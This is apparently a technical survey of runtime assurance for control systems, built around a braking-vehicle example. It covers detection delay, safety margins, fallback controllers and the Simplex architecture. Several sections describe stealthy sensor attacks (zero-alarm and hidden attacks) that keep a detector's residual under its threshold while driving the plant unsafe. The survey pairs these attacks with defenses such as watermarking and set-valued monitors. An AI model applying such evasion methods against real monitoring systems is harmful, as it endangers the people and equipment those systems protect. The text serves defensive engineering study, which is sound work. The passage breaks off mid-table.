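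The generalized test is similarly limited, because Banerjee and colleagues define it only for changes of at least some minimum size. Zhu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *RoS-Guard*, also need a minimum size, ρ, for a linear system whose matrix is uncertain. They bound the worst-case expected delay by 2hσ²/ρ², where h is the alarm threshold and σ² the noise variance. However, their theorem requires a threshold that grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ. The delay bound then also grows in proportion to γ, so the guarantees together give little assurance of fast detection. In their simulations, false alarms were rarer than required and delays were shorter than the bound.

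Uncertainty about the old dynamics also slows detection. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that, if the old distribution could be any member of a set, the information rate in the lower bound is the divergence from the new distribution to that set. This is why the table of brake commands compares ice with θ = 6, the nearest allowed value. Some methods also learn the old dynamics from the data. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a delay guarantee for a two-state system whose transition probabilities are unknown both before and after the change. Learning these probabilities reduces the evidence from n steps by an amount proportional to log n, much as in the mixture of betting monitors.

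For learned models, *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) replaces the log-likelihood ratio with a bounded score. The detection delay is then about the alarm threshold divided by the average score after the change. Engineers can bound the false alarms before deployment, but they can estimate the delay only for changes they have anticipated, because they cannot calculate the average score in advance for a change they have never observed.

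## Sensor attacks and other mismatches that detectors cannot see

A mismatch is undetectable, however long the monitor runs, if the assumed model could have produced the same measurements. Gentle braking on an icy uphill road is an example, because brakes with θ = 6 and an allowed disturbance would give the same speed readings.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the condition for linear systems. Let y(x₀, a, t) be the measurements at time t if the system starts in state x₀ and an attack or fault a acts on it. Then a is undetectable if, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂,

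y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

Leaks, power-line outages and sensor failures enter these equations the same way an attack does. However, an attacker can choose *a* to satisfy the condition, whereas a fault satisfies it only by chance.

Noise makes attacks easier to hide, because the detector has to tolerate some deviation. In their review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call an attack stealthy if it keeps the detector's output at or below the alarm threshold. In one example, an operator supplies water to a network of seven tanks but measures only the level of the first. An attack on the supply commands keeps the detector's output below the threshold while driving the sixth tank's level far from its target.

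### Zero-alarm and hidden attacks

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes two ways of evading a detector. A zero-alarm attack keeps the residual under the threshold at every step. Random noise normally causes some false alarms, so an operator might notice when they stop. A hidden attack avoids this by reproducing the normal alarm rate. It can also do more damage, because the detector does not register how far the residual exceeds the threshold.

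Hashemi and colleagues assume a worst case in which the attacker knows the model and the detector exactly and can read and change every measurement.

### Bounding the damage

Engineers can calculate how much harm an undetectable attack could do. They let the residual take any value that raises no alarm, compute every state the system could then reach, and check whether any of those states are unsafe. If none are, an attack that raises no alarm can still make the system perform badly but cannot make it unsafe.

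Suppose an attacker can falsify the braking vehicle's speedometer. The vehicle's observer corrects its speed estimate by half of each residual, so a residual of at most τ can shift the estimate by at most τ/2 per step. The controller holds the estimated speed at 20 m/s, so the true speed can rise by up to τ/2 per step. A trusted second measurement corrects the estimate every 20 steps, or two seconds. If we ignore disturbances between these corrections, the true speed can reach 20 + 10τ m/s.

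The vehicle starts full braking 43 m from the obstacle and may need v²/11 m to stop from a true speed of v m/s. Normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s.

| Alarm threshold τ (m/s) | Average time between false alarms | Highest true speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.2 seconds | 21.0 | 40.1 |
| 0.15 | 37 seconds | 21.5 | 42.0 |
| 0.20 | 26 minutes | 22.0 | 44.0 |

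At a threshold of 0.20, the reachable set includes speeds from which the vehicle cannot stop in time. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 excludes those speeds but causes a false alarm every 37 seconds. Without the trusted measurement, no positive threshold would be low enough, because the error could keep growing.

Hashemi and colleagues avoid unlimited growth by considering only systems that are stable without control. Their detector squares the residual, scales it by its normal variance and compares the result with a threshold α. The part of the reachable set due to the attack grows in every direction in proportion to √α. With two sensors, the false-alarm rate is e^(−α/2). Reducing this rate from 5 to 1 per cent therefore raises α from 6.0 to 9.2, which makes that part of the set 24 per cent wider in every direction.

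Hashemi and colleagues simulated a system with two states and two sensors, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Their calculated ellipses fitted the states reached by zero-alarm attacks fairly closely. With a single threshold, there is no finite bound on the states that hidden attacks can reach, although the reachable set grew noticeably only when the detector's output during alarms was 10 or 100 times the threshold. They suggest combining detectors or finding a way to cap the largest residuals.

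### Monitoring the controller's commands

If an attacker can change only the measurements, the attack harms the machine through the controller's commands. Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, therefore monitor the commands. They compute one set that contains all the states a stealthy attack could produce while the system stays in its safe set, and a second that contains all the commands that could occur in those states. A command outside the second set shows that an attack is driving the system out of its safe set.

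They tested this on a simulated three-tank system whose observer they had deliberately tuned to allow many stealthy attacks:

| Attack begins | Safety violated | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 42.3 s | 59.8 s |
| 175 s | 188.1 s | 218.4 s |
| 340 s | 388.5 s | None |

The method detected two attacks that the ordinary detector missed, but not until 17.5 and 30.3 seconds after the damage had occurred. Escudero and colleagues attribute the delays to using ellipsoids, which also contain commands that no safe run could produce. They propose tighter shapes and time-varying sets.

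### Equivalent controllers with different weaknesses

Designers can also shrink the reachable set by changing the controller. But Anand and colleagues note that if the only goal were to minimize the effect of attacks, the best controller for a stable system would ignore its sensors.

*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the system's normal behaviour fixed. Without disturbances or attacks, the model links the sensor readings to one another, so a controller can get the same information from different combinations of sensors. Among the controllers that behave identically under these conditions, the method searches for the one with the smallest bound on the states a stealthy attack can reach.

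They applied the method to a model of four water tanks fed by two pumps. The table gives the sum of the squared half-axes of the ellipsoid that encloses the reachable set:

| Sensors under attack | Original controller | Optimized controller |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 |
| Tank 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Tanks 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 |

The original controller does not use the sensor in tank 4, so almost nothing could be gained there. The other reductions, of 11 to 16 per cent, are modest, since they shorten the ellipsoid's axes by only about 6 to 8 per cent overall. In a simulated attack on the sensor in tank 1, the optimized controller protected tanks 1 and 4 better but tanks 2 and 3 slightly worse.

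The method requires that the sensors outside the attacker's control can detect any motion that does not die out on its own. The tanks meet this condition even if the attacker controls all four sensors, because their levels settle on their own. The vehicle's speed does not settle in the model, so the vehicle would need at least one sensor outside the attacker's control.

### When the switching condition cannot be evaluated

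Runtime assurance combines an unverified controller, often a learned one, with a verified fallback and a monitor that switches to the fallback when the state nears the edge of the safe region. Safety proofs usually assume that the monitor knows the state exactly, or that its errors are random with known rates. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) shows that an attack on the measurements can make both assumptions false.

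Suppose a vehicle is 30 m from an obstacle and has two speedometers. One shows 15 m/s and the other 20 m/s, and an attacker may control either of them. At 15 m/s the vehicle needs at most 20.5 m to stop, but at 20 m/s it may need 36.4 m. The readings are the same whichever speed is the true one, so the monitor cannot tell whether the vehicle still has room to stop. Better sensors of the same kind or more computing power would not help. Engineers also cannot describe the monitor by an error rate, because the attacker decides which true speed produces these readings, and that choice is not random.

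A third speedometer solves the problem if the attacker controls at most one, because the two that agree must then be right. In general, to withstand an attacker who controls q measurement channels, the system must be 2q-sparse observable, which means that the remaining channels still determine the state after any 2q are removed. The number is 2q because the same data can have two explanations, each with a different set of q channels under attack.

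Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety if the monitor switches only after the state leaves a predefined trigger region. The proof of necessity assumes that the unverified controller can drive the system into the ambiguous unsafe state. With noise, the condition is still necessary but not sufficient.

A monitor can stay safe without meeting the condition if it is allowed to switch too early. It computes every state consistent with the measurements and switches if any of these states lies outside the trigger region. Al-Eryani compared this set-valued monitor with others on a simulated mobile network of six cells. The network could tolerate one corrupted channel, but the attacker controlled two. A load deviation above 1 counted as unsafe.

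| Monitor | Largest load deviation | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one consistent state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches when the data are ambiguous | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Set-valued | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Set-valued, using an outdated estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The last row shows the effect of a delay in the calculation. The measurements give the state at the start of a time window, so the monitor has to project the whole set forward to the present before deciding. The least-squares monitor happened to stay safe in this run, but it has no guarantee of safety.

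The set-valued monitor makes the system safer but less available. An attacker who can bring the system to the edge of the trigger region can force it into fallback at will. The monitor also needs a correct upper bound on the number of corrupted channels, since otherwise the true state may be outside its set. Noise can also make the consistency test wrongly reject the true state, which excludes it from the set.

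Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016) apply the same principle to cars at a junction in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*. Their supervisor allows only commands that are safe for every position the cars could be in. A higher alarm threshold enlarges the set of possible positions, so the supervisor must restrict traffic more. The method assumes that each car's first position report is genuine and that attacks have a maximum duration. They suggest using the longest time a car can take to cross as this maximum.

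### What redundant sensors need

Extra sensors help if they force the attacker to falsify more readings consistently. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor. A false speed reading is easy to spot if the reported torque is impossible at that speed, so the attacker has to falsify the torque too.

Which sensors an attacker can reach matters more than how many there are. Al-Eryani's network has six channels based on handset reports, which attackers can manipulate, and some counters inside the base stations, which he assumes they cannot. The network tolerated one corrupted handset channel when it had two counters, and all six when it had three, because the three counters alone determined the state.

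The requirement is also weaker if the monitor needs to know only part of the state. When Al-Eryani defined safety by the total load instead of the load in every cell, the network could tolerate three corrupted channels, up from one.

### What a secret input signal needs

Watermarking adds a small random signal to the input and checks whether the measurements respond to it. It is used mainly against replay attacks, in which the attacker replaces current measurements with old recordings. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes a basic version in which the actuator adds the signal and keeps its values private.

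Suppose the vehicle brakes at u = 0.2 plus a secret signal that is randomly +0.05 or −0.05 at each step. The drop in speed should then vary by 0.0375 m/s in either direction. A replayed recording does not respond to the current signal, so the missing response appears in the residual. The monitor multiplies each residual by the sign of the secret signal and averages the results. If residuals in normal operation are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the average over 16 steps typically differs from zero by about 0.0125 m/s. During a replay, its expected size is three times as large, 0.0375 m/s.

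A stronger signal makes detection easier but disturbs the control more. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) therefore proposes choosing the signal that maximizes the probability of detection within a fixed limit on performance loss. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the test to camera images by learning how the images should change with the commands.

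The test signal must stay secret, and the monitor must be able to apply it to the real machine. Even then, it does not expose every attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a test signal to a linear system does not change which attacks are undetectable. The system's genuine response to the signal adds to the other measurements, so a false component that was consistent with the model remains consistent with it.

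In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) combine extra inputs with trusted sensors. The trusted sensors limit which readings are possible in normal operation, and the authors choose the inputs to separate these readings from those possible under each suspected attack. If the two sets do not overlap, the monitor can detect the attack with certainty.

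### What actuator limits need

Actuator limits reduce the effect that false measurements can have on the machine. If the vehicle's motor can add at most 0.03 m/s per step, the true speed in the speedometer example cannot rise above 20.6 m/s in two seconds, whatever the alarm threshold. The vehicle then needs at most 38.6 m to stop, which is less than the 43 m available.

The attacker must be unable to change these limits, and the limits must leave the controller enough power for normal operation and emergencies. Limiting acceleration makes trips somewhat longer, but limiting braking would lengthen every emergency stop. Anand and colleagues describe methods for choosing limits that keep the reachable set away from dangerous states, and note that strict limits can worsen normal performance.

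### The same blind spots without an attacker

The reachable-set calculation also applies to ordinary faults. If the speedometer is correct and the residual stays within 0.20 m/s during full braking, the vehicle loses at least 0.55 m/s per step, whether its brakes are worn or the road is wet. It therefore stops from 20 m/s within 36.4 m, even if θ is outside the assumed range. A small residual during gentle braking gives no such assurance about an emergency stop, because gentle braking may not reveal the ice.

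A test that a capable attacker could evade, such as a short tap on the brakes, may still expose a fault, because a fault does not adapt to the monitor.

A single physical cause can corrupt more sensors than the designers allowed for. A car with three speedometers that count wheel turns can use a majority vote to reject one faulty reading, but voting doesn't help when all the wheels lock on ice, because all three speedometers then share the same error.

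## Keeping enough safety margin for the detection delay

Even a detectable mismatch takes time to detect, and the normal controller keeps acting on a wrong model until the alarm is raised. The system can stay safe during this delay only if it already has enough safety margin when the mismatch begins.

### The margin condition

Let D be the longest possible time from the start of the mismatch until the fallback has control of the machine. D includes the detection delay, the computing time and the switching time. Some monitors, such as Al-Eryani's, obtain the state only as it was at the start of a measurement window, so D also includes that lag. At ten samples a second, a ten-sample window adds 0.9 s to D.

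The condition follows in four steps:

1. Let I be an invariant set of the fallback under the changed dynamics, lying inside the safe set. If the state is in I when the fallback takes over, the system stays safe from then on.
2. Let Rₜ(x) be the set of states the system could be in t seconds after a change that begins in state x. It covers every change the designers want to survive and every allowed disturbance, with the normal controller still in charge.
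3. The alarm may come early or late, so the state has to be in I at every moment when the fallback might take over:

   Rₜ(x) ⊆ I for all t from 0 to D

4. The change may begin at any time. While the assumed model still holds, the normal controller therefore has to keep the system among the states x that satisfy this condition.

As with the vehicle one metre from the wall, keeping Rₜ(x) in the safe set would not be enough. Al-Eryani notes that lowering the false-alarm rate uses up the same margin, because the monitor then switches only after a larger deviation.

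### How it differs from ordinary robustness

If D is zero, the condition only requires x to be in I. If D is infinite, the normal controller has to keep the system in I forever under the changed dynamics, which is ordinary robustness. For values in between, the fallback has to handle the change permanently, but the normal controller only has to spend D seconds without putting the system in a state from which the fallback cannot recover.

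The difference is large when the fallback can do something the normal controller cannot. Suppose a valve fault reduces the vehicle's braking strength θ to 2 m/s², and a separate emergency brake bypasses the valve and provides at least 6 m/s². If the vehicle brakes fully from 20 m/s and the emergency brake takes over after 0.5 s, it travels 9.75 m before the takeover and at most 30.08 m after it, ignoring disturbances. It stops within about 39.8 m, compared with 100 m if it used only the faulty valve.

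Ice is a harder case because it weakens every brake, including the emergency brake. Even with emergency braking, the vehicle then needs v²/4 metres to stop, and any delay adds to that distance.

### The highest safe speed

At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop on the assumed road and 100 m on ice, again ignoring disturbances. With 40 m of clear road, it appears to have 6.7 m to spare. If the road is icy and the vehicle brakes fully at once, the monitor raises the alarm after one step. By then the vehicle is moving at 19.8 m/s and needs 98 m to stop, but has only 38 m left. It hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s. A faster monitor would not prevent the collision, because the vehicle is already outside the fallback's invariant set before it begins to brake.

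The vehicle therefore has to drive more slowly before it knows about the ice. Suppose it can see 40 m ahead, an obstacle may appear at that distance, and the vehicle holds its speed v until full braking starts D seconds later. It stops in time if

v·D + v²/(2θ) ≤ 40

With D = 0.5 and θ = 6, this becomes v² + 6v ≤ 480, so the highest safe speed is 19.1 m/s. With θ = 2, it becomes v² + 2v ≤ 160, and the highest safe speed is 11.7 m/s.

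| Delay D | Highest speed, assumed road only (m/s) | Highest speed, ice included (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 21.9 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 s | 19.1 | 11.7 |
| 1 s | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| 2 s | 13.0 | 9.3 |

At a delay of 0.5 s, allowing for ice lowers the safe speed by 7.4 m/s, or 39 per cent. A kilometre then takes 86 seconds instead of 52, even on dry roads. Better monitoring would recover little of this speed, since eliminating the delay altogether would raise the safe speed for ice by only 1 m/s. With the worst allowed disturbances, the safe speeds at 0.5 s fall to 18.4 m/s for dry roads and 10.2 m/s for ice.

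The calculation treats D as given, but D depends on how the vehicle drives. If it holds its speed and only taps its brakes every ten seconds, ice can go unnoticed for ten seconds, and the highest speed that satisfies the condition is 3.7 m/s. A vehicle that brakes as soon as it sees the obstacle stops sooner because it doesn't have to identify the ice first. Full braking is the right response on either surface, so in this emergency all the protection comes from the lower speed.

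*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) measures the margin in monitor cycles. It classifies a vehicle's situations by risk as "safer", "safe" or "unsafe". In "safer", the monitor can misclassify the risk for two cycles before the vehicle loses its RSS distance. The limit is one cycle in "safe" and zero in "unsafe". A monitor that samples four times more slowly may miss the change from "safer" to "safe" and activate the trusted controller too late. The cycle time also has to suit every speed and acceleration in the operating conditions. In the braking example, the vehicle travels 1.2 m during each additional 0.1 s cycle at 11.7 m/s, and 1.9 m at 19.1 m/s.

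### Caution only after an alarm

In *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022) use detection to make a controller less conservative. They consider attackers who can set some of a machine's actuators to any value. Their earlier control law guarded against attack at all times, which made it cautious even when there was no attack. The newer method uses an ordinary control law and switches to the cautious one only after an alarm.

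A barrier function B, which is at most zero in the safe set, supplies the alarm. The system can leave the safe set only if B is rising when it reaches zero. An attack hides the actual input, so the monitor cannot calculate this rate from the model. It estimates the rate from two measurements taken τ seconds apart:

(B now − B τ seconds ago)/τ

If the second derivative of B is at most η in magnitude, the estimate is wrong by at most ητ/2. The monitor raises an alarm at the boundary unless the estimate is at or below −ητ/2. Garg and colleagues prove that the monitor cannot miss an attack that would push the system out of the safe set, although it can raise false alarms.

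An alarm at the boundary leaves no time to respond, so the monitor starts checking earlier, in a band where B lies between −c and 0. Inside the band B may still rise, but the permitted rate falls exponentially with time. This reduces false alarms, and the monitor is designed to ignore attacks that cannot make the system unsafe. Recovery requires that, at every point in the band, the actuators the attacker cannot control can stop B from rising, whatever the attacker does with the others.

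The margin condition sets the minimum width c of the band. If B can rise by at most r per second before the cautious law takes over, it can rise by up to rD during a delay of D, so c must be at least rD. For the vehicle on ice, a suitable barrier function is B = v²/4 − s, where s is the distance to the obstacle. At a steady 11.7 m/s, B rises by 11.7 m per second, so a delay of 0.5 s requires a band of 5.8 m. Adding the 34.2 m that the vehicle needs to stop gives the 40 m of visible road. With detection, the controller doesn't need the cautious law between attacks, but it must still keep the band free.

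### Certificates that expire

The margin can also be measured in seconds. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, converts a safety certificate, which normally describes a region of safe states, into the time for which it will remain valid. Suppose a control law's certificate is valid while h(x) is at least zero, and h falls no faster than some known rate α(h). The remaining time is then at least

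Φ(x) = ∫₀ʰ⁽ˣ⁾ ds/α(s)

Designers work out this formula before deployment, so the controller only has to plug in the current state. In Malik's example, a car follows another at up to 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Here h is the distance beyond a required gap of 5.55 m, which already allows for measurement error and 0.18 s of reaction time. In the worst case, h shrinks at √(16 + 16h) m/s, so 3 m of spare distance lasts at least 0.5 s.

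The controller uses the expiry time to decide when to act. If a new control law takes 20 ms to compute and check and the current certificate expires in 19 ms, the new law will not be ready in time. Let L be the longest time needed to compute, check and hand over a new law, and Δt the interval between checks. Malik's scheduler requests a new law when Φ falls to L + 2Δt. If no acceptable law has taken over by the time a check finds Φ at or below Δt, the fallback takes control.

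The proof relies on Φ falling by at most one second per second. Φ was above Δt at the previous check, so it is still above zero when the fallback takes over. The designers have to verify in advance that every state with Φ between 0 and Δt is in the fallback's invariant set. The margin condition requires the same kind of containment, but with distance instead of time.

In simulations, a scheduler that reacted only when the cars were 3 m apart fell 12.45 m short of the required gap, and one that reacted at 5.55 m fell 8.05 m short. Malik's scheduler always kept the gap at least 0.44 m above the requirement, as did another scheduler that simulated the cars' motion ahead at every check. That scheduler needed 121 microseconds per check, compared with 2 for Malik's. In most settings, however, Malik's scheduler never had to request a new law, so the tests provide little evidence about handovers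 under time pressure.

Malik's latency covers computing and handover, and his proof assumes that the dynamics in the certificate are right. If they are wrong, the certificate may expire earlier than Φ indicates. To allow for a change in the dynamics, designers must calculate α from the changed dynamics and include the detection delay in the time budget. For the vehicle on ice at a steady speed, the remaining time is (s − v²/4)/v, which is 0.5 s at 11.7 m/s with 40 m of clear road. The proof also assumes that the fallback takes effect instantly. If brake pressure takes 0.2 s to build up, the fallback must start when Φ reaches Δt + 0.2 s.

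### The risk left by an imperfect monitor

Real monitors sometimes miss a mismatch or detect it too late. Sylvester Kaczmarek models this in *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026). According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors, described by its measured rates of missed and false alarms and its measured latency distribution. From these he derives an upper limit on the probability of failure over a finite period.

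A simple bound shows how such measurements combine. A failure requires the monitor to miss a mismatch, to raise the alarm after more than D seconds, or to hand over in time to a fallback that then fails. Adding the probabilities gives

P(failure) ≤ N·(q + p) + η

Here N is the expected number of mismatches in the period, q the probability of missing one, p the probability of a late alarm and η the total risk from the fallback. If a vehicle meets ice ten times in a winter, with q and p both at 1 per cent and η at 0.1 per cent, the limit is 20.1 per cent. A larger margin reduces p, because more alarms come in time, but it doesn't affect q. False alarms add nothing to the risk if the fallback is safe whenever it starts, though they interrupt the task.

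The result is only as accurate as the measured rates, which depend on what the vehicle is doing. For example, a monitor that detects ice in 99 per cent of hard stops detects none while the vehicle coasts. Rates can also change between calibration and use. *RESCUE* (2026), an evaluation of monitors for robot policies, reports that one detector had a false-alarm rate of 26.5 per cent, although its threshold had been set to give 5 per cent on validation data. The bound also does not cover deliberate attacks, for which there is no error rate to measure.

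The probability p also depends on how long a rescue remains possible. *RESCUE* compares the time of each alarm with a recoverability horizon, the point after which an intervention can no longer save the run. If the robot carried on as before, every real monitor tested raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a horizon. The horizon often came early in these runs, so a late alarm does not necessarily mean the monitor was slow. All 262 failures were tasks that the robot had not finished within 220 steps, so the result does not cover crashes.

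*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) assigns a risk to each step instead of each mismatch. At every step, a verifier approves a set of actions, and αₜ limits the probability that this set contains an action that is not viable. A separate certificate covers the fallback with a residual risk of η. Adding these limits over T steps bounds the probability of a failure by

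α₁ + … + α_T + η

This holds for any controller the certificate covers. At ten steps a second, the average αₜ must be less than 3 in 10 million to keep the verifier's share below 1 per cent for an hour.

Calibration on whole runs can replace some of these separate estimates. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses conformal calibration to keep the probability of a missed alarm in a new run at or below a chosen δ. If the new run comes from a different distribution than the calibration runs, the bound includes an extra term, which can be large after a change that was absent from those runs.

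### Delays without a maximum

The margin condition requires an upper bound on the detection delay, which many monitors lack. If disturbances have hard limits, a T-detectable fault is detected within T samples. Under Gaussian noise there is no such bound, because the noise can always hide a change for one more step. Designers then have to choose a delay D and accept some probability p that the alarm comes later. The margin argument still applies when the alarm comes within D, so for each mismatch there is a probability of at least 1 − p that the fallback takes over while it can still keep the system safe.

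The size of D for a given p depends on what the designers know about the delay. If they know only its average, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a delay of at least D is at most the average divided by D. *CENTRY* (2026), a probabilistic model for monitoring AI risk, also converts a limit on the expected delay into a time by which detection is highly probable. The paper notes that the result can be loose if the limit is conservative.

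The table shows how much this knowledge helps the vehicle on ice. The vehicle has 40 m of clear road and holds its speed until the alarm. The designers accept a 1 per cent probability of a late alarm.

| What the designers know about the delay | Delay to allow for | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| It never exceeds 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 11.7 |
| It has an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5 s | 2.3 s | 8.9 |
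| Its average is 0.5 s | 50 s | 0.8 |

An average delay alone is therefore almost useless for setting a safety margin. The average in the last two rows also has to hold for the conditions in which the change occurs, because an average over many test drives could hide a much longer delay during gentle braking.

A percentile of the computing time isn't a maximum either. In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek reports that a safety supervisor for a simulated lunar rover took 0.35 ms in the median cycle and 0.48 ms at the 99th percentile. At one cycle every 2 ms, about five cycles a second may take longer than 0.48 ms, and the percentile doesn't show how much longer. The uncertainty probably matters little here, because one of the supervisor's rules requires more than two seconds before any predicted collision.

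Designers can also avoid relying on an alarm by requiring regular evidence that the model still holds. The controller may then use a smaller margin only for a limited time after a successful test, much as certificates expire in Trakas and colleagues' method. If a test fails, gives no clear result or does not take place, the vehicle slows down, so it does not keep driving with the smaller margin just because no alarm was raised.

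Suppose a braking test shows that θ is at least 7.1, and the brakes fade by at most 0.1 m/s² per second. The vehicle keeps driving at 20 m/s with 33 m of clear road ahead. Even with the worst disturbances and further fading during the stop, the test result is enough to guarantee a safe stop for the next 4.3 s, provided that full braking can then start at once. By the end of that time, the vehicle must have passed another test or slowed down enough to stop with weaker brakes.

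This works for gradual changes, because the designers can limit how far θ falls between tests, but not for a patch of ice with a sharp edge, because a test on dry asphalt gives no information about the road a metre further on. If a patch like this could begin anywhere in the 40 m ahead, the vehicle still has to keep to 11.7 m/s, however recently it tested its brakes.

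## What the system can safely do once its model is refuted

An alarm shows that the normal controller's model is wrong but does not supply a correct one, and the machine still has to act in the next tenth of a second. The fallback therefore needs its own safety argument, based on assumptions that still hold after the alarm.

### Why a fallback keeps the system safe

The argument for a fallback has five premises:

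1. When the fallback takes over, the state lies inside the safe set, in a subset that is invariant under the fallback for a wide class of dynamics models.
2. The true dynamics belong to that wide class, and disturbances stay within the bound assumed for it.
3. Errors in the state estimate are no larger than the designers allowed for.
4. The actuators that the fallback uses still work.
5. The fallback ends in a resting condition that is itself safe.

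If the first four premises hold, the system stays safe for as long as the fallback runs. The fifth matters because few fallbacks can run forever. A drone, for example, can hover only until its battery is empty.

For the braking vehicle, the fallback is full braking and the resting condition is standing still. Suppose the wide class contains every braking strength θ from 2 to 9 m/s². In the worst case, full braking then reduces the speed v by 0.15 m/s per step, so the invariant set contains the states in which the remaining distance is at least v²/3.

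### What the alarm does to the premises

The data that refuted the narrow range, 6 to 9, may also refute the wide one. The drop of 0.20 m/s from the earlier ice example still fits the wide range. If full braking reduces speed by only 0.10 m/s, however, θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the proof for the fallback no longer holds either. Full braking may still be the best available action, but it is not guaranteed to be enough. A monitor can run the same test on both ranges so that operators know which guarantee, if any, still holds.

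Passing this test can be weak evidence that the fallback will work. Suppose the vehicle brakes at u = 0.3 and loses 0.05 m/s. The observation refutes the narrow range for θ, but it fits any θ from 0 to 3.3, so it doesn't show whether the brakes are strong enough for the fallback.

Whether the state is in the fallback's invariant set depends on the margin that the normal controller kept before the alarm. Checking it also requires a reliable state estimate, and a faulty sensor may have caused the alarm. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves a limit on what a monitor can do in this situation. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let a be the probability of approving it in the unsafe state, b the probability of refusing it in the safe state, and δ the degree to which the data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).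 Then

a + b + δ ≥ 1

If the monitor receives the same data whether an action is safe or unsafe, and designers accept a 1 per cent risk of approving it when it is unsafe, the monitor must refuse it at least 99 per cent of the time when it is safe. A fallback that needs little information avoids part of this problem. For example, a vehicle with a broken speedometer can still brake fully, because the command is the same at every speed, but it cannot determine whether it will stop in time.

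A failed actuator can disable both the normal controller and the fallback. For example, a sticking brake valve may keep closing until θ falls below 2, and full braking is then no longer proven safe.

Standing still is not always safe either. With θ = 2, the brakes can hold the vehicle only on slopes up to about 20 per cent. Makers of automated vehicles call their resting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition that reduces crash risk, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

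### The options and their assumptions

| Response to the alarm | What must still be true |
|---|---|
| Continue cautiously with a wider uncertainty set | The wider set contains the true dynamics, the state is already in its invariant set, and the sensors and actuators work |
| Switch to a simple verified controller | The same, for the model used to verify that controller |
| Stop or shut down | The machine can stop in the space available, and standing still there is safe |
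| Learn a new model | There is time to collect informative data safely, and the new model can represent whatever changed |
| Hand over to a person | The person is available, understands the situation in time and has working controls |

Stopping usually requires the least knowledge of the dynamics, but it ends the task and is impossible for an aircraft in flight. Designers can also combine the options, for example by learning a new model while a verified controller keeps the system safe.

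### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, is the classic form of runtime assurance. At each control step, it works as follows:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. A decision module predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The module checks whether the verified controller could recover from that state.
4. If so, the machine carries out the action.
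5. If not, the verified controller takes over immediately.

The switch comes in time because the module checked the current state one step before the machine entered it. This holds only if the predictions are accurate, the verified controller's model is right, and the unverified controller has no other way to reach the actuators.

Retries can undermine a statistical version of the check. Suppose each test wrongly approves an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time, and the unverified controller keeps proposing actions until one passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* calculates that, if the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one unsafe action is 40 per cent after ten unsafe proposals and 92 per cent after 50. The paper's remedy is the limit described earlier, which covers the whole approved set and holds however many actions the controller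 proposes.

#### A robot that needed extra margin

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system with two verified controllers to steer a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Before deployment, they calculated the states from which each controller can recover, for each of several ranges of path curvature. While driving, the robot looks up the states for the curvature ahead. The controller designed for 1.0 m/s can recover from more states, but the one designed for 1.5 m/s usually recovers faster.

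In the first simulations, the robot followed the same equations used in the proof, and the unverified controller's steering was reversed for three seconds in each run. Predicting one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. The switch came at an average deviation of 0.44 m with both verified controllers available, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one or the other was, so having both gave the unverified controller slightly more room.

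On the real robot, a prediction of one step was far too short. The table gives the largest deviation from the path on three circular tracks, again with steering faults:

| Prediction horizon | 1.0 m/s controller | 1.5 m/s controller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
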